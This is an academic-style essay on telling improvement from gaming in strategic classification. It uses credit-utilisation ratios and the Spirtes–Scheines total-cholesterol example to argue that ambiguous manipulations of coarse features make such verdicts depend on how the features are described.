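# Ambiguous Manipulations and the Choice of Causal Variables in Judging Gaming

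## What gaming and improvement mean in a causal model

Credit utilisation is the balance on a credit card divided by its limit. myFICO's *How FICO scores look at credit card limits*, a consumer page from the company behind the FICO credit score, gives the example of Alice, who owes $10,000 on a card with a $20,000 limit and so has a utilisation of 50 per cent. The company uses the ratio to predict risk. Generally, the higher the ratio, the more likely the borrower is to default on a credit account within the next two years. The limit affects the score only through the ratio.

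Alice can lower her utilisation by repaying debt or by getting the card issuer to raise her limit. Experian's *What Is a Credit Utilization Rate?* lists both among its tips, and Chase's *How credit utilization affects your credit score* adds that a higher limit works only if spending does not rise with it. If Alice repays $5,000, her utilisation falls to 25 per cent. It falls by the same amount if the issuer instead doubles her limit to $40,000, but she still owes $10,000.

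The fact that one number can change in two ways complicates the distinction computer scientists draw between improvement and gaming. A credit score comes from a classifier, a rule that takes in facts about a person, called features, and returns a prediction that a lender or employer acts on. The label is the true quality or outcome being predicted, in this case whether the borrower repays. People who know roughly how a classifier works have a reason to adapt to it. The verdict on an adaptation is improvement if it raises the label, and gaming if it raises the prediction without raising the label.

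Some cases of gaming are easy to judge. US credit-scoring models have traditionally treated a card account on which someone is an "authorised user" (allowed to spend but not liable for the charges) like that person's own account. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes how credit-repair companies therefore sell places on strangers' old, well-kept accounts. The buyer never receives a card, and the stranger's good history enters the buyer's record without any change in how the buyer repays debt. The paper cites an estimate that one such account moves 28 per cent of subprime borrowers and 35 per cent of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment.

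Strategic classification, the branch of machine learning that studies how people adapt to classifiers, at first treated every adaptation as gaming. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, observe that the conventional set-up assumes true outcomes stay the same when features change, so it rules out improvement by assumption. Researchers who drop that assumption need another way to tell gaming from improvement, and intuition is sometimes unreliable. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, cite evidence against the idea that rewarding punctuality makes employees more productive, though they grant that it sounds plausible. In place of intuition, they propose a formal definition stated in terms of causes.

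### A causal model of a job applicant

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and a remainder term for everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects turns the equations into a causal graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the approach to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Miller and colleagues use Judea Pearl's modern version.

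Their running example is a software company that uses a classifier to filter job applicants. One feature is the applicant's contributions (X) to open-source software, whose code is public and which outsiders may help to write. In past data, X goes together with the applicant's engineering skill (Y), and two simple graphs could explain why. The arrow runs from X to Y if people learn by contributing, or from Y to X if skilled people are more inclined to contribute.

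The numbers in this illustration are not from the paper. Contributions and skill are measured relative to the average applicant, so zero is average. U stands for the remainders, which are all random with mean zero.

- The learning model: X := U_X, and Y := X/2 + U_Y.
- The signalling model: Y := U_Y, and X := Y + U_X.

Suppose the remainders are normally distributed, with variances of 2 for U_X and ½ for U_Y in the learning model, and of 1 for both in the signalling model. The two models then produce the same distribution of data, so they cannot be distinguished from records of past applicants, however many there are. In both models, applicants with contributions x have an average skill of x/2, so a company that trains a classifier on those records will learn to predict a skill of x/2 under either one.

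The models differ in whether intervening on contributions changes skill. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, replacing whatever normally determines it. To intervene on X, we replace its equation with a constant, such as X := 4, and leave every other equation alone. An applicant with X = 2 has an expected skill of 1 under both models. If we set her contributions to 4, her predicted skill rises from 1 to 2. In the learning model, her expected skill also rises to 2, because X occurs in the equation for Y. In the signalling model, X does not occur in that equation, so her expected skill is still 1 and the prediction is now too high.

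### The definition of Miller, Milli and Hardt

A verdict on a classifier requires some account of what people will do in response to it. Miller and colleagues assume that they do whatever pays best. A person with features x chooses an action a from those open to her, and the action moves her features to x + a. She gains the prediction f(x + a), where f is the classifier, and she bears a cost c(a; x), which may depend on where she started. Her best response is the action a* that makes

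f(x + a) − c(a; x)

as large as possible. The symbol Δ(x, f) stands for the features she ends up with, x + a*. In the hiring example, suppose that an action of size a costs a²/8. Each extra unit of contributions earns half a point of predicted skill, and beyond a = 2 a further unit costs more than that, so every applicant adds exactly 2.

Miller and colleagues then define the improvement that the classifier incentivises as a difference between two averages:

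I(f) = E_X E[ Y_{X:=Δ(x,f)}({X = x}) ] − E[Y]

In the formula, Y_{X:=Δ(x,f)} is the label in the altered model, after an intervention has given the person the features she chose in response to f. The intervention sets only the features she changed; the others still follow their own equations and may change as a result. The part in braces, {X = x}, means that her features were originally x. Those original features give information about unmodelled factors, such as talent or spare time, that stay the same through the change. An applicant who moves from 2 to 4 may therefore differ from applicants who were already at 4, which is why the prediction goes wrong in the signalling model.

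The inner E averages over those unmodelled factors among people who started at x, and the outer E_X averages over all starting points in the population. E[Y] is the average label with no adaptation, so subtracting it gives the change in the average label that the classifier causes. Miller and colleagues compare this change to the effect of a medical treatment, with exposure to the classifier as the treatment.

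If I(f) is greater than zero, the classifier incentivises improvement. Otherwise, in their wording, it incentivises gaming. In the hiring example, I(f) is 1 under the learning model and 0 under the signalling model, although the data, the classifier and the applicants' behaviour are the same in both.

There is also a version for people with particular features x:

I(f; x) = E[ Y_{X:=Δ(x,f)}({X = x}) ] − E[Y | X = x]

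The first term is the one already explained, without the outer average. The second, E[Y | X = x], is the average label among people with features x who have not adapted. For applicants at X = 2, the learning model gives 2 − 1 = 1. Miller and colleagues present this as improvement at the individual level, but it is still an average over everyone with the same features.

Since the verdict turns on the direction of an arrow, and data alone may not reveal the direction, nobody can reliably reward improvement without some causal knowledge. Miller and colleagues prove a general result of this sort. Suppose that someone had a procedure that always found a classifier with I(f) > 0 where one exists. Given a graph with its connections known but its arrowheads missing, that person could recover every arrowhead by running the procedure once per connection. (The proof assumes that wherever an arrow exists,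 some intervention on the cause raises the effect on average.)

A classifier that uses only a non-causal feature can still raise the label if people find it easier to change that feature together with a causal one than to change it by itself. Miller and colleagues give this counterexample to the rule of thumb that reliance on causal features means improvement and reliance on other features means gaming.

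### Where harm belongs

Miller and colleagues describe gaming in two ways that do not match. Their introduction describes it as a response that changes the prediction but not the label. Under their formal definition, a classifier incentivises gaming whenever I(f) is zero or negative, and a negative value means that people's responses make the label worse on average. Suppose an applicant gives up studying to pile up easy contributions and becomes a weaker engineer. The informal description does not fit her, because her skill has changed. But a classifier that pushed applicants in general to behave like her would incentivise gaming under the formal definition.

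The formal wording has other consequences that the paper does not discuss. If nobody responds to a classifier, I(f) = 0, so it "incentivises gaming" even though no one has done anything. If half the population gains three points of skill in response to a classifier and the other half loses one, I(f) = 1, so it incentivises improvement even though half the population became less skilled. The definition applies to classifiers and must be extended to judge a single person's adaptation. The natural extension keeps the formal treatment of harm and restores the prediction, which I(f) omits. An adaptation is then gaming if it raises the prediction without raising the label, and it is also harmful if the label falls.

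Raising a credit limit could cause this kind of harm, because it can lower utilisation temporarily and still leave the borrower owing more. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) follows accounts in Federal Reserve data that cover more than 70 per cent of the US credit card market. After a bank raised the limit on an account, the share of the limit that the borrower carried as debt from month to month fell, then returned to its earlier level within about six months. Because the limit was higher, the same share meant more debt, and the added debt was about 30 per cent of the increase in the limit.

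This evidence is only suggestive. The banks initiated these increases, and a borrower who asks for a higher limit to raise a score may behave differently. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (2025), the longer paper by the same economists, also warns that causal effects are hard to identify here because banks may raise limits in response to borrowers' behavior. More debt also doesn't necessarily lead to default, which is the outcome the score predicts.

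### One value, one effect

In a structural causal model, once the unmodelled factors have fixed values u, an intervention determines the value of every other variable. Y_{X:=x}(u) is therefore a single number, and the average in I(f) is well defined only because of this. But using this notation means assuming that "set X to x" describes one thing that could happen to a person, with one effect on the label. It also means taking the list of features as given.

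Utilisation does not fit the first of these assumptions. Miller and colleagues do not discuss it, and the inference drawn here from their definition is not theirs. Write the ratio as R and consider the intervention R := 0.25 for Alice. She could owe $5,000 on a limit of $20,000, or $10,000 on a limit of $40,000, or any other balance on a limit four times its size. Suppose for simplicity that the chance of repayment depends only on how much she owes. Then reaching 25 per cent by repaying debt is improvement, and reaching it through a higher limit is gaming. A model that contains R but neither the balance nor the limit gives the same value of Y for both. The averages in I(f) do not distinguish them either, because they are taken over differences between people, and these are two things the same person might do.

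The supposition about debt also favours repayment. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) discusses a news item about two people with equal incomes, card debts and credit limits who each receive a $1,200 stimulus cheque. One puts all of it towards the debt, while the other repays $600 and saves $600. The first gets a higher credit score, though their debts net of savings are equal. Repaying reduces debt, but how far it raises the chance of future repayment depends on where the money came from.

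A defender of the definition can restore the two verdicts for Alice by entering the balance and the limit as separate variables and leaving the ratio to the classifier. Miller and colleagues allow this, since they describe their causal model as including all the relevant features and let the classifier use only some of them. But the definition doesn't require this separation or give a test for when the list of features is fine enough. The balance itself can change in more than one way. According to myFICO's *What Should My Credit Utilization Ratio Be?*, card companies typically report the balance as of the monthly statement's closing date, so a borrower who pays shortly before that date rather than shortly after shows a lower balance with the same spending and habits.

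Later work has mostly kept the list of features fixed and classified each one. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) divides features into causal ones, such as income in a loan decision, and spurious ones, such as education, which in the paper's example predicts repayment only because social background influences both. Effort on causal features can improve the outcome, while effort on spurious features that change the prediction is gaming. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) likewise assigns improvement to some features and gaming to others.

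*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects to sorting features in advance because this requires expert knowledge that is often unavailable. On this view, each feature is either causal or not, but the modeller may not know which. Better knowledge of the causal graph would not help with a feature like utilisation or total cholesterol, whose components can have different effects.

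The hiring example has the same flaw. "Open-source contributions" covers both correcting a spelling mistake in a manual and designing a component on which thousands of other programs depend. An applicant can raise her count by forty with an afternoon of spelling corrections or a year of difficult engineering. If people become better engineers by doing difficult engineering, the year of work raises her skill and the afternoon adds almost nothing to it. But the learning model assigns half a point to every contribution, so both add twenty points.

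## The total-cholesterol example and what makes a manipulation ambiguous

The problem with utilisation is an old one in the theory of causal inference. Spirtes and Scheines, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in the early 2000s in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, using an example about cholesterol. The main accounts of causal inference assume, as the definition of Miller and colleagues does, that how we set a variable doesn't matter. Spirtes and Scheines argue that it often does, and that the problem comes from variables defined in terms of other variables.

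In their story, researchers conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and they recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, and that low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol causes heart disease while high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol prevents it. Low-cholesterol diets differ in the proportions of the two, so experiments with these diets give very different results.

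Total cholesterol is a coarse variable whose components are HDL and LDL. A realisation is a particular setting of the components that yields a given total. An intervention on the total is an ambiguous manipulation ("manipulation" is the older word for intervention) if it leaves open which realisation comes about. The act itself can still be specific, since anyone who follows a particular diet ends up with a particular amount of each kind of cholesterol. The abstract of the journal version, *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), places the ambiguity in the description of the act. Someone who claims to manipulate the defined variable is in fact manipulating its underlying variables, possibly without knowing that they exist.

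No experiment can avoid this by changing the total while holding both components fixed. Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Aggregation* that the link between an aggregate and its parts is definitional, so an intervention cannot break it the way it can break a causal link.

Spirtes later made a related point in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*. A manipulation sets some variables and lets the others follow their normal course, so what an action manipulates depends on which other variables the model contains. A diet that raises only LDL manipulates total cholesterol in a model with no finer variables, but it manipulates LDL in a model that includes both LDL and HDL.

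### The invented numbers

Spirtes and Scheines make up probabilities for their example. HDL is high with probability .2 and LDL with probability .4, independently of each other. Total cholesterol is Low if both are low, High if both are high, and Medium if only one is high. Multiplying these probabilities gives the population shares in this table.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Chance of heart disease |
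|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | .48 | .4 |
| High | Low | Medium | .12 | .1 |
| Low | High | Medium | .32 | .8 |
| High | High | High | .08 | .3 |

Setting total cholesterol to Medium gives a chance of heart disease of .1 if HDL is the one that ends up high, and .8 if it is LDL. The rate in the whole population is

.48 × .4 + .12 × .1 + .32 × .8 + .08 × .3 = .484

so the same intervention, described in terms of the total, can take people well below the average risk or well above it. Consider a dieter who starts with high levels of both kinds and a risk of .3. If her diet brings down her LDL, her total falls to Medium and her risk falls to .1. If it brings down her HDL instead, her total falls by exactly as much and her risk rises to .8.

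It is tempting to look for a single answer in the population data. Among people whose total is already Medium, the rate of heart disease is

(.12 × .1 + .32 × .8) / .44 ≈ .61

The figure of .61 is an average of .1 and .8, and nobody in the example has that risk. It is closer to .8 because people at Medium with high LDL outnumber those with high HDL by eight to three. That ratio reflects how common the two conditions are in the population and does not depend on what any particular diet or drug does. An intervention would give an average of .61 only if it produced the two realisations in the same proportion. Tsao and colleagues warn against treating an intervention as if it meant waiting for people with the right total to turn up, which is sampling rather than experimenting. The population rate of .484 is not the effect of an intervention either, because it describes what happens when nobody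 intervenes.

A researcher who could see only total cholesterol would find heart disease in 40 per cent of people at Low, about 61 per cent at Medium and 30 per cent at High. Medium would look like the worst level, even though it includes the people with the lowest risk in the table.

### Four answers to one question

Spirtes and Scheines consider four possible answers to the question "What is the effect of manipulating total cholesterol to Medium on heart disease?" The most informative answer for someone with no further information is that the chance of heart disease will be either .1 or .8.

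Another option is to put a prior probability on each realisation and average. If w is the probability that LDL is the component that ends up high, the expected chance of heart disease is

.8w + .1(1 − w) = .1 + .7w

This equals the population rate of .484 when w is about .55. Someone who considers the two realisations equally likely gets .45 and concludes that the intervention lowers risk. Someone who borrows the proportions in the population (w = 8/11) gets .61 and concludes that it raises risk. Both priors look reasonable, and nothing in the data on total cholesterol can decide between them. (Spirtes and Scheines mention the Bayesian strategy without working it through, so this calculation is an addition to theirs.)

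One can also simply answer "can't tell", because the information given does not fix the effect. The remaining possibility is to state one of the possible numbers, such as .1, with no sign that it is one of several. Spirtes and Scheines call this answer misleading, and it is the one that a randomised clinical trial would produce. (Their conference draft at this point calls it "the third" kind of answer, a slip, since it comes fourth in their own list.)

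Suppose a trial moves 1,000 people to Medium total cholesterol with a drug that leaves them with high HDL and low LDL, and about 100 of them develop heart disease. A second trial uses a drug that leaves people with low HDL and high LDL, and about 800 develop it. Both trials may be well run, and researchers would describe each as measuring the effect of "setting total cholesterol to Medium", but neither shows that the result depends on the drug. A single trial that used both drugs would produce an average that depended on how many people took each. Repeating a trial with the same drug would produce the same result, which would be falsely reassuring. Researchers would discover the dependence only by changing the total another way or by measuring HDL and LDL separately.

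### Determinate effects

A coarse variable doesn't always cause this problem. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the chances of heart disease, to .1 if both components are low, .3 if exactly one is high, and .8 if both are high. Setting the total to Medium still doesn't specify which component is high, but the chance of heart disease is .3 either way. They call an effect determinate when it is the same for every realisation of the coarse value.

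The two examples include two other illnesses. High HDL raises the chance of Disease 1 from .2 to .9, and high LDL raises the chance of Disease 2 from .3 to .8. The next table gives the chance of each outcome after an intervention that sets total cholesterol to Medium.

| Realisation | Heart disease, first example | Heart disease, second example | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDL high, LDL low | .1 | .3 | .9 | .3 |
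| HDL low, LDL high | .8 | .3 | .2 | .8 |

In the second example, an intervention on the total has a determinate effect on heart disease but an indeterminate one on Disease 1 and Disease 2. Whether a variable is safe to intervene on therefore depends on which outcome we care about. It also depends on the value we set the variable to. In the first example, the effect on heart disease is indeterminate only at Medium, because Low and High can each be realised in only one way.

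How often should we expect an effect to be determinate? Tsao and colleagues answer this for linear models. Suppose that an aggregate A is a weighted sum of components, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, and that a unit of each component changes the outcome by β₁, β₂ and so on. The way in which someone raises A makes no difference if there is a single number τ such that

β_j = τα_j for every component j.

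They call this proportional aggregation, which means that each component must affect the outcome in proportion to its weight in the aggregate. If A is years of education and each year counts equally towards the total, an extra year of kindergarten would have to raise later wages by as much as an extra year of high school. Tsao and colleagues consider that a rather strong assumption.

When it fails, the range of effects can be wider than the effects of the components would suggest. One of their simulations has two components with equal weights and effects of 1 and 2. Raising the aggregate by one unit through the first component adds 1 to the outcome, and raising it through the second adds 2. Adding two units of the first and removing one of the second also raises the aggregate by one unit, but leaves the outcome unchanged. Removing two units of the first and adding three of the second raises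 the aggregate by the same amount and the outcome by 4.

The sign of an effect can depend on the realisation even when the components all have effects in the same direction, unlike HDL and LDL in the story. The economists Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, study this with data on children's enrichment activities, such as homework, music lessons and sport. A child who does homework and takes up music goes from one activity to two. So does a child who drops homework and takes up music and sport. Caetano and colleagues call the second comparison incongruent, because the total goes up while one component goes down. They prove that such comparisons can make the effect of the aggregate negative even if every activity is beneficial. In their application, incongruent comparisons make up at least 30 to 40 per cent of the weight in some estimates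 of the effect of one more unit of enrichment time. Estimates that exclude those comparisons are roughly twice as large.

### What can be learned when ambiguity is allowed

Spirtes and Scheines also ask how much an analyst can still infer from data without assuming that every manipulation is unambiguous. In their first example, the analyst has records of total cholesterol, heart disease, Disease 1 and Disease 2, but not of HDL or LDL, and there may be other hidden common causes. The four recorded variables give twelve questions about the effect of setting one variable on another, and Spirtes and Scheines ask which of these can be answered reliably given enough data.

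If the analyst assumes that manipulations are unambiguous, six of the twelve answers are "can't tell" and the other six are "none", meaning no effect. If the analyst allows for ambiguity, ten answers are "can't tell", and only the two about the effects of Disease 1 and Disease 2 on each other are still "none".

Some of the lost answers were false. An analyst who assumes no ambiguity concludes that setting total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1, but in the model that generated the data, raising the total by raising HDL increases the chance of Disease 1 from .2 to .9. The answers about the effects of heart disease on the other two illnesses were correct, since heart disease is not a coarse variable in the example. But an analyst who doesn't know which recorded variables have hidden components has to give these up as well.

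In the second example, allowing for ambiguity raises the number of "can't tell" entries only from four to six. The analyst can still learn the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, which equals the rate of heart disease among people observed at each cholesterol level. Disease 1 carries information about HDL, and Disease 2 about LDL. If either component affected heart disease beyond its contribution to the total, then among people with the same total, those with Disease 1 would have a different rate of heart disease from those without it. The two rates are the same in this example, which is how the analyst can learn the effect of the total.

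To use the clue, Spirtes and Scheines have to weaken faithfulness, a standard assumption of methods that infer causes from data. Faithfulness means that every statistical independence between variables results from the structure of the causal graph, not from a coincidence among the numbers. In the second example, heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL given the total only because two probabilities both happen to be .3, so strict faithfulness would rule out determinate effects in advance. Spirtes and Scheines adopt a modified version that permits this kind of equality. They leave open whether there are practical general algorithms that stay both correct and informative when manipulations may be ambiguous.

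### Confounding, measurement error and differences between people

Ambiguity is easy to mistake for confounding, in which a common cause of two variables makes one look like a better or worse lever on the other than it is. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, give an example with three variables:

Z₂ := N₂, Z₁ := Z₂ + N₁, Z₃ := Z₁ + 5Z₂ + N₃

The N terms are independent random noise with variance 1. Z₂ affects both of the other variables, so it confounds the relation between them. The covariances that Weichwald and Peters report imply that observing one more unit of Z₁ predicts 3.5 more units of Z₃, but setting Z₁ one unit higher raises Z₃ by only 1. The observational figure is the wrong value for the effect of Z₁ on Z₃, but a right value exists, and an experiment that randomised Z₁ would find it.

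In the cholesterol example, there is no confounding between the components and heart disease. People observed with high HDL and low LDL have a heart disease rate of .1, and an intervention that gave people those levels would produce the same rate. An analyst with complete data on both components could predict the effect of any diet whose effects on them were known, but does not know which diet someone has in mind. Randomisation cannot supply that information, and both Tsao and colleagues and Caetano and colleagues stress that the problem remains under random assignment.

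Measuring the coarse variable more accurately does not help either. Even if a laboratory measured total cholesterol without error, setting it to Medium would still give .1 or .8. LDL, by contrast, could have a single effect on heart disease even if the blood test for it were very noisy, and better tests would reveal that effect. Statisticians can often correct for measurement error if they know enough about the instrument. But Tsao and colleagues find that standard corrections do not carry over to aggregates, because the size of the correction depends on which change in the components the analyst intends.

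Differences between individuals are harder to separate from ambiguity, because both lead to effects that vary across a sample. An extra year of education might raise one person's wages more than another's because one is more talented, or because they studied different things that year. Caetano and colleagues imagine a student who could take a five-year degree in engineering or a four-year degree in economics. Part of the apparent effect of the extra year is the effect of studying engineering, and this variation exists even for a single student. Similarly, the dieter with high HDL and high LDL could have either of two risks after lowering her total cholesterol, and learning more about her genes or habits would not determine which. Epidemiologists call this problem "multiple versions of a treatment."

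### Does HDL cholesterol protect the heart?

Spirtes and Scheines call their example hypothetical, but *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) retells it as history, with diet experiments that disagreed on whether higher total cholesterol raised or lowered heart disease. Its formal diagnosis is that a model with both LDL and HDL cannot be transformed into one with only total cholesterol without contradiction. Both versions assume that HDL is protective, which was the common view at the time but has not held up well.

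The belief had good support at first. Many observational studies found less heart disease in people with more HDL cholesterol, according to *A Latent Mixture Model for Heterogeneous Causal Mechanisms in Mendelian Randomization* (Iong, Zhao and Chen, 2020). There was also a plausible mechanism, in which HDL particles remove excess cholesterol from tissues, and so HDL became known as the "good cholesterol".

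Drug companies then developed torcetrapib, dalcetrapib and anacetrapib to raise HDL cholesterol. All three inhibit CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Torcetrapib increased deaths, dalcetrapib made no clear difference to heart disease, and anacetrapib reduced coronary events modestly. Iong and colleagues sum up the CETP trials as showing no cardiovascular benefit or only a modest one.

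These results count against the simple view that raising HDL cholesterol protects the heart, but they don't isolate the effect of HDL, because a drug can do more than change its target. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, and anacetrapib also lowered LDL cholesterol. Berzuini and Bernardinelli (2026), in *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research*, illustrate the general problem with the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Doctors knew that frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack predicted sudden death, so suppressing them seemed sensible. Encainide and flecainide suppressed them, but patients who stayed on the drugs died at a higher rate than those who switched to a placebo. The trial could not show whether the suppression itself was harmful or the drugs caused harm in another way.

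A side effect of this kind differs from an ambiguous manipulation. Blood pressure is not a component of HDL cholesterol, so a drug that changes both has changed two variables, and a more selective drug could in principle change only one. Even a perfectly selective intervention on total cholesterol has to change HDL or LDL.

Genetic studies can test the effect of HDL without a drug. Mendelian randomisation relies on people inheriting genetic variants more or less at random, so a variant is something like a lifelong experiment. If a variant raises HDL cholesterol, shares no common causes with heart disease and affects heart disease only through HDL cholesterol, we can divide its effect on heart disease by its effect on HDL cholesterol to get the effect per unit. The last condition is hard to meet because many variants that change HDL cholesterol also change LDL cholesterol or triglycerides,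 another fat in the blood. Iong and colleagues describe how Voight and colleagues, in an influential 2012 study, therefore based their main argument on a variant in the gene LIPG that had no significant association with either. Carriers of the variant did not have the lower risk of heart disease that the protective theory predicts. Other HDL variants gave varied results.

Raising total cholesterol would be an ambiguous manipulation even if HDL had no effect on heart disease. Suppose the chance of heart disease is .4 with low LDL and .8 with high LDL, whatever the HDL level (again, these numbers are only for illustration). A person who starts with low levels of both can reach a Medium total by raising HDL, which leaves her risk at .4, or by raising LDL, which doubles it. The effect on her risk still depends on how she raises her total, but she can no longer lower her risk by raising it.

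### Are HDL and LDL cholesterol coarse too?

Splitting total cholesterol into two parts is an improvement only if each part has a determinate effect. Iong and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for HDL. If HDL cholesterol had one effect on heart disease, all valid genetic variants should imply about the same effect per unit, so if their effects on heart disease are plotted against their effects on HDL cholesterol, the points should fall near one straight line. When they plotted the variants from recent large studies, a single line fitted badly. Their statistical model sorted the variants into two clusters with different slopes.

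One explanation for the clusters is that HDL cholesterol is a coarse variable. Different biological pathways may change different components of it, and those components may have different effects on heart disease, say β₁ and β₂. Variants on different pathways would then give different estimates even though each is a valid instrument. Another explanation is that HDL cholesterol has a single effect β, but some pathways also affect heart disease by a separate route. A variant on such a pathway would give an estimate of β + α/θ, where α is the pathway's effect on heart disease through the separate route and θ is its effect on HDL cholesterol. Iong and colleagues derive both patterns. Estimates from variants on the same pathway agree in either case, so we can't tell from the two clusters alone whether HDL cholesterol has components with different effects.

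The evidence that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease is much stronger, and it comes from several different ways of lowering LDL. Berzuini and Bernardinelli review this evidence with the question of routes in mind. Statins inhibit HMGCR, an enzyme involved in making cholesterol. In the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study, 4,444 patients with coronary heart disease took either a statin or a placebo for a median of 5.4 years, and 431 patients on the statin had a major coronary event, compared to 622 on placebo. A newer class of drugs inhibits PCSK9, a protein that breaks down the receptors the liver uses to remove LDL from the blood. In the FOURIER trial, 27,564 patients with cardiovascular disease who were already on statins received either evolocumab, one of these newer drugs, or a placebo. Over a median of 2.2 years, 9.8 per cent of those on evolocumab had a cardiovascular event, compared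 to 11.3 per cent on placebo.

Genetic data allow a closer comparison. In a study of 112,772 people, Ference and colleagues compared variants that mimic the two kinds of drug. For each reduction of 10 mg/dL in LDL cholesterol, the odds of a heart attack or coronary death were 19 per cent lower, whether the variants were in HMGCR or PCSK9. We would expect this if the effect of LDL cholesterol on heart disease were determinate.

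Berzuini and Bernardinelli are more careful. Both kinds of variant lower LDL cholesterol by making more receptors available to remove it. The agreement between the variants counts against the idea that each target has its own separate effect on the heart, but it does not rule out that the receptors protect the heart by some route other than LDL cholesterol. To test this, researchers would need something that lowers LDL cholesterol without affecting the receptors.

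The same limitation applies to the number of LDL particles. LDL cholesterol is the number of particles multiplied by the average amount of cholesterol in each, so it can fall because there are fewer particles or because each carries less. Receptors take up whole particles, so treatments that work through receptors reduce the number of particles along with the cholesterol. Comparing these treatments with each other therefore cannot show which of the two matters. If the number is what matters, then LDL cholesterol is itself a coarse variable, and a treatment that only lowered the cholesterol in each particle would improve the blood test result but do little for the heart.

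Diabetes may provide a real case of an intervention with a determinate effect on one outcome but not on another. In 20 trials with 129,170 participants, starting or intensifying statin treatment raised the odds of developing diabetes by 12 per cent. In the genetic data, the odds rose by 13 per cent with the HMGCR variants and 11 per cent with the PCSK9 variants for each 10 mg/dL reduction in LDL cholesterol. In FOURIER, the estimated increase in risk was 5 per cent, with an interval from a 6 per cent decrease to a 17 per cent increase, so the trial did not settle whether the treatment raises the risk.

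Berzuini and Bernardinelli set out four possible explanations for the diabetes risk. Lower LDL cholesterol might itself cause diabetes. More active receptors might bring too much cholesterol into cells, including those that make insulin. Both treatments might cause weight gain. Or the harm might be specific to HMGCR, though this cannot be the whole explanation if the PCSK9 variants raise the risk too. If more active receptors cause the harm, two treatments could lower LDL cholesterol by the same amount and protect the heart equally well, while only one of them caused diabetes. This would not be an ambiguous manipulation in the strict sense, because receptor activity is a cause of LDL cholesterol and not a component of it. But a doctor who knew only the change in LDL cholesterol would be just as unable to predict diabetes. Berzuini and Bernardinelli propose a genetic comparison with variants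 that lower LDL cholesterol without changing receptor availability, but they have not identified a validated set of such variants.

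## How the description of the features changes the verdict

A person can lower her total cholesterol in a way that helps her heart or in a way that harms it, and a classifier that uses only the total treats both alike. No published work seems to raise this problem, though it looks like an obvious one for any definition of gaming. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) comes close with an example in which a change in drinking or diet changes a person's cholesterol, but it treats cholesterol as a single feature without parts. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) applies the worry of Spirtes and Scheines to attributes such as race, age and gender. It concludes that it is an open empirical question whether anyone can build such coarse variables and keep the causal profile of their components, but it does not extend the point to gaming.

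*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who don't know which of several classifiers is in force, which is a different ambiguity from the one discussed here. Keeping them unsure can help the institution. In one simulation, accuracy was 88.4 per cent when people knew the classifier and 99.2 per cent when there were three possibilities.

The arguments below therefore come from neither literature, although the definition of improvement is from Miller and colleagues and the cholesterol figures are from Spirtes and Scheines. A few other numbers are invented for illustration. The arguments are against the assumption, stated explicitly in *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), that changing a causal feature is genuine improvement and changing a non-causal feature is gaming.

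### A reward for lower total cholesterol

A US regulation lets group health plans offer a discount to members whose screening results fall in a normal or healthy range (Federal Register, 2013). The possible screenings include a test for "high cholesterol", with no distinction between HDL and LDL. Plans must give members outside the range another way to earn the discount, such as meeting a health coach or following a walking programme.

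Imagine an insurer that predicts heart disease from total cholesterol alone and charges less when the predicted risk is lower. In the population that Spirtes and Scheines invented, this insurer would have no reason to reward a fall from High to Medium, because heart disease is more common at Medium. But suppose we change how common the two components are, so that HDL is high with probability .5 and LDL with probability .2, and leave every effect on the heart as it was. Now 40 per cent of people have only high HDL and 10 per cent have only high LDL, and the rate of heart disease at Medium is

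(.4 × .1 + .1 × .8) / .5 = .24

The rate at High is still .3. An insurer with accurate records of this population would rightly predict a lower risk for people at Medium and offer them a discount.

A member with high levels of both kinds can earn the discount in two ways. The label is staying free of heart disease, so a lower risk means a higher label.

| What she lowers | Predicted risk | Actual risk | Verdict |
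|---|---|---|---|
| LDL | .3 to .24 | .3 to .1 | Improvement |
| HDL | .3 to .24 | .3 to .8 | Gaming, and harmful |

People can game the score because the insurer sees the same change and gives the same discount in both rows. If every way of reaching Medium had the same effect on the heart, the member could not pick one that earned the discount without helping her heart. (If that shared effect were zero, every change would be gaming, but her choice of method would make no difference to her heart.) When the effects differ, she can choose the easiest way, even if it does less for her heart. *How Strategic Agents Respond* assumes that a unit of improvement takes more effort than a unit of manipulation. If that holds for cholesterol, members will tend to earn the discount through the change the insurer least wants.

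A change can count as gaming even if the member doesn't intend to cheat. Someone who has never heard of HDL may in good faith follow a diet that lowers it. The change is still gaming under the definition, which refers only to the prediction and the label.

Much of the older work on strategic classification assumes a "qualification function" that gives a person's true quality from her features. Miller and colleagues describe this as the strongest possible causal model. In the example, no function of total cholesterol gives even the chance of disease, because an intervention that produces a Medium total can lead to a chance of .1 or .8.

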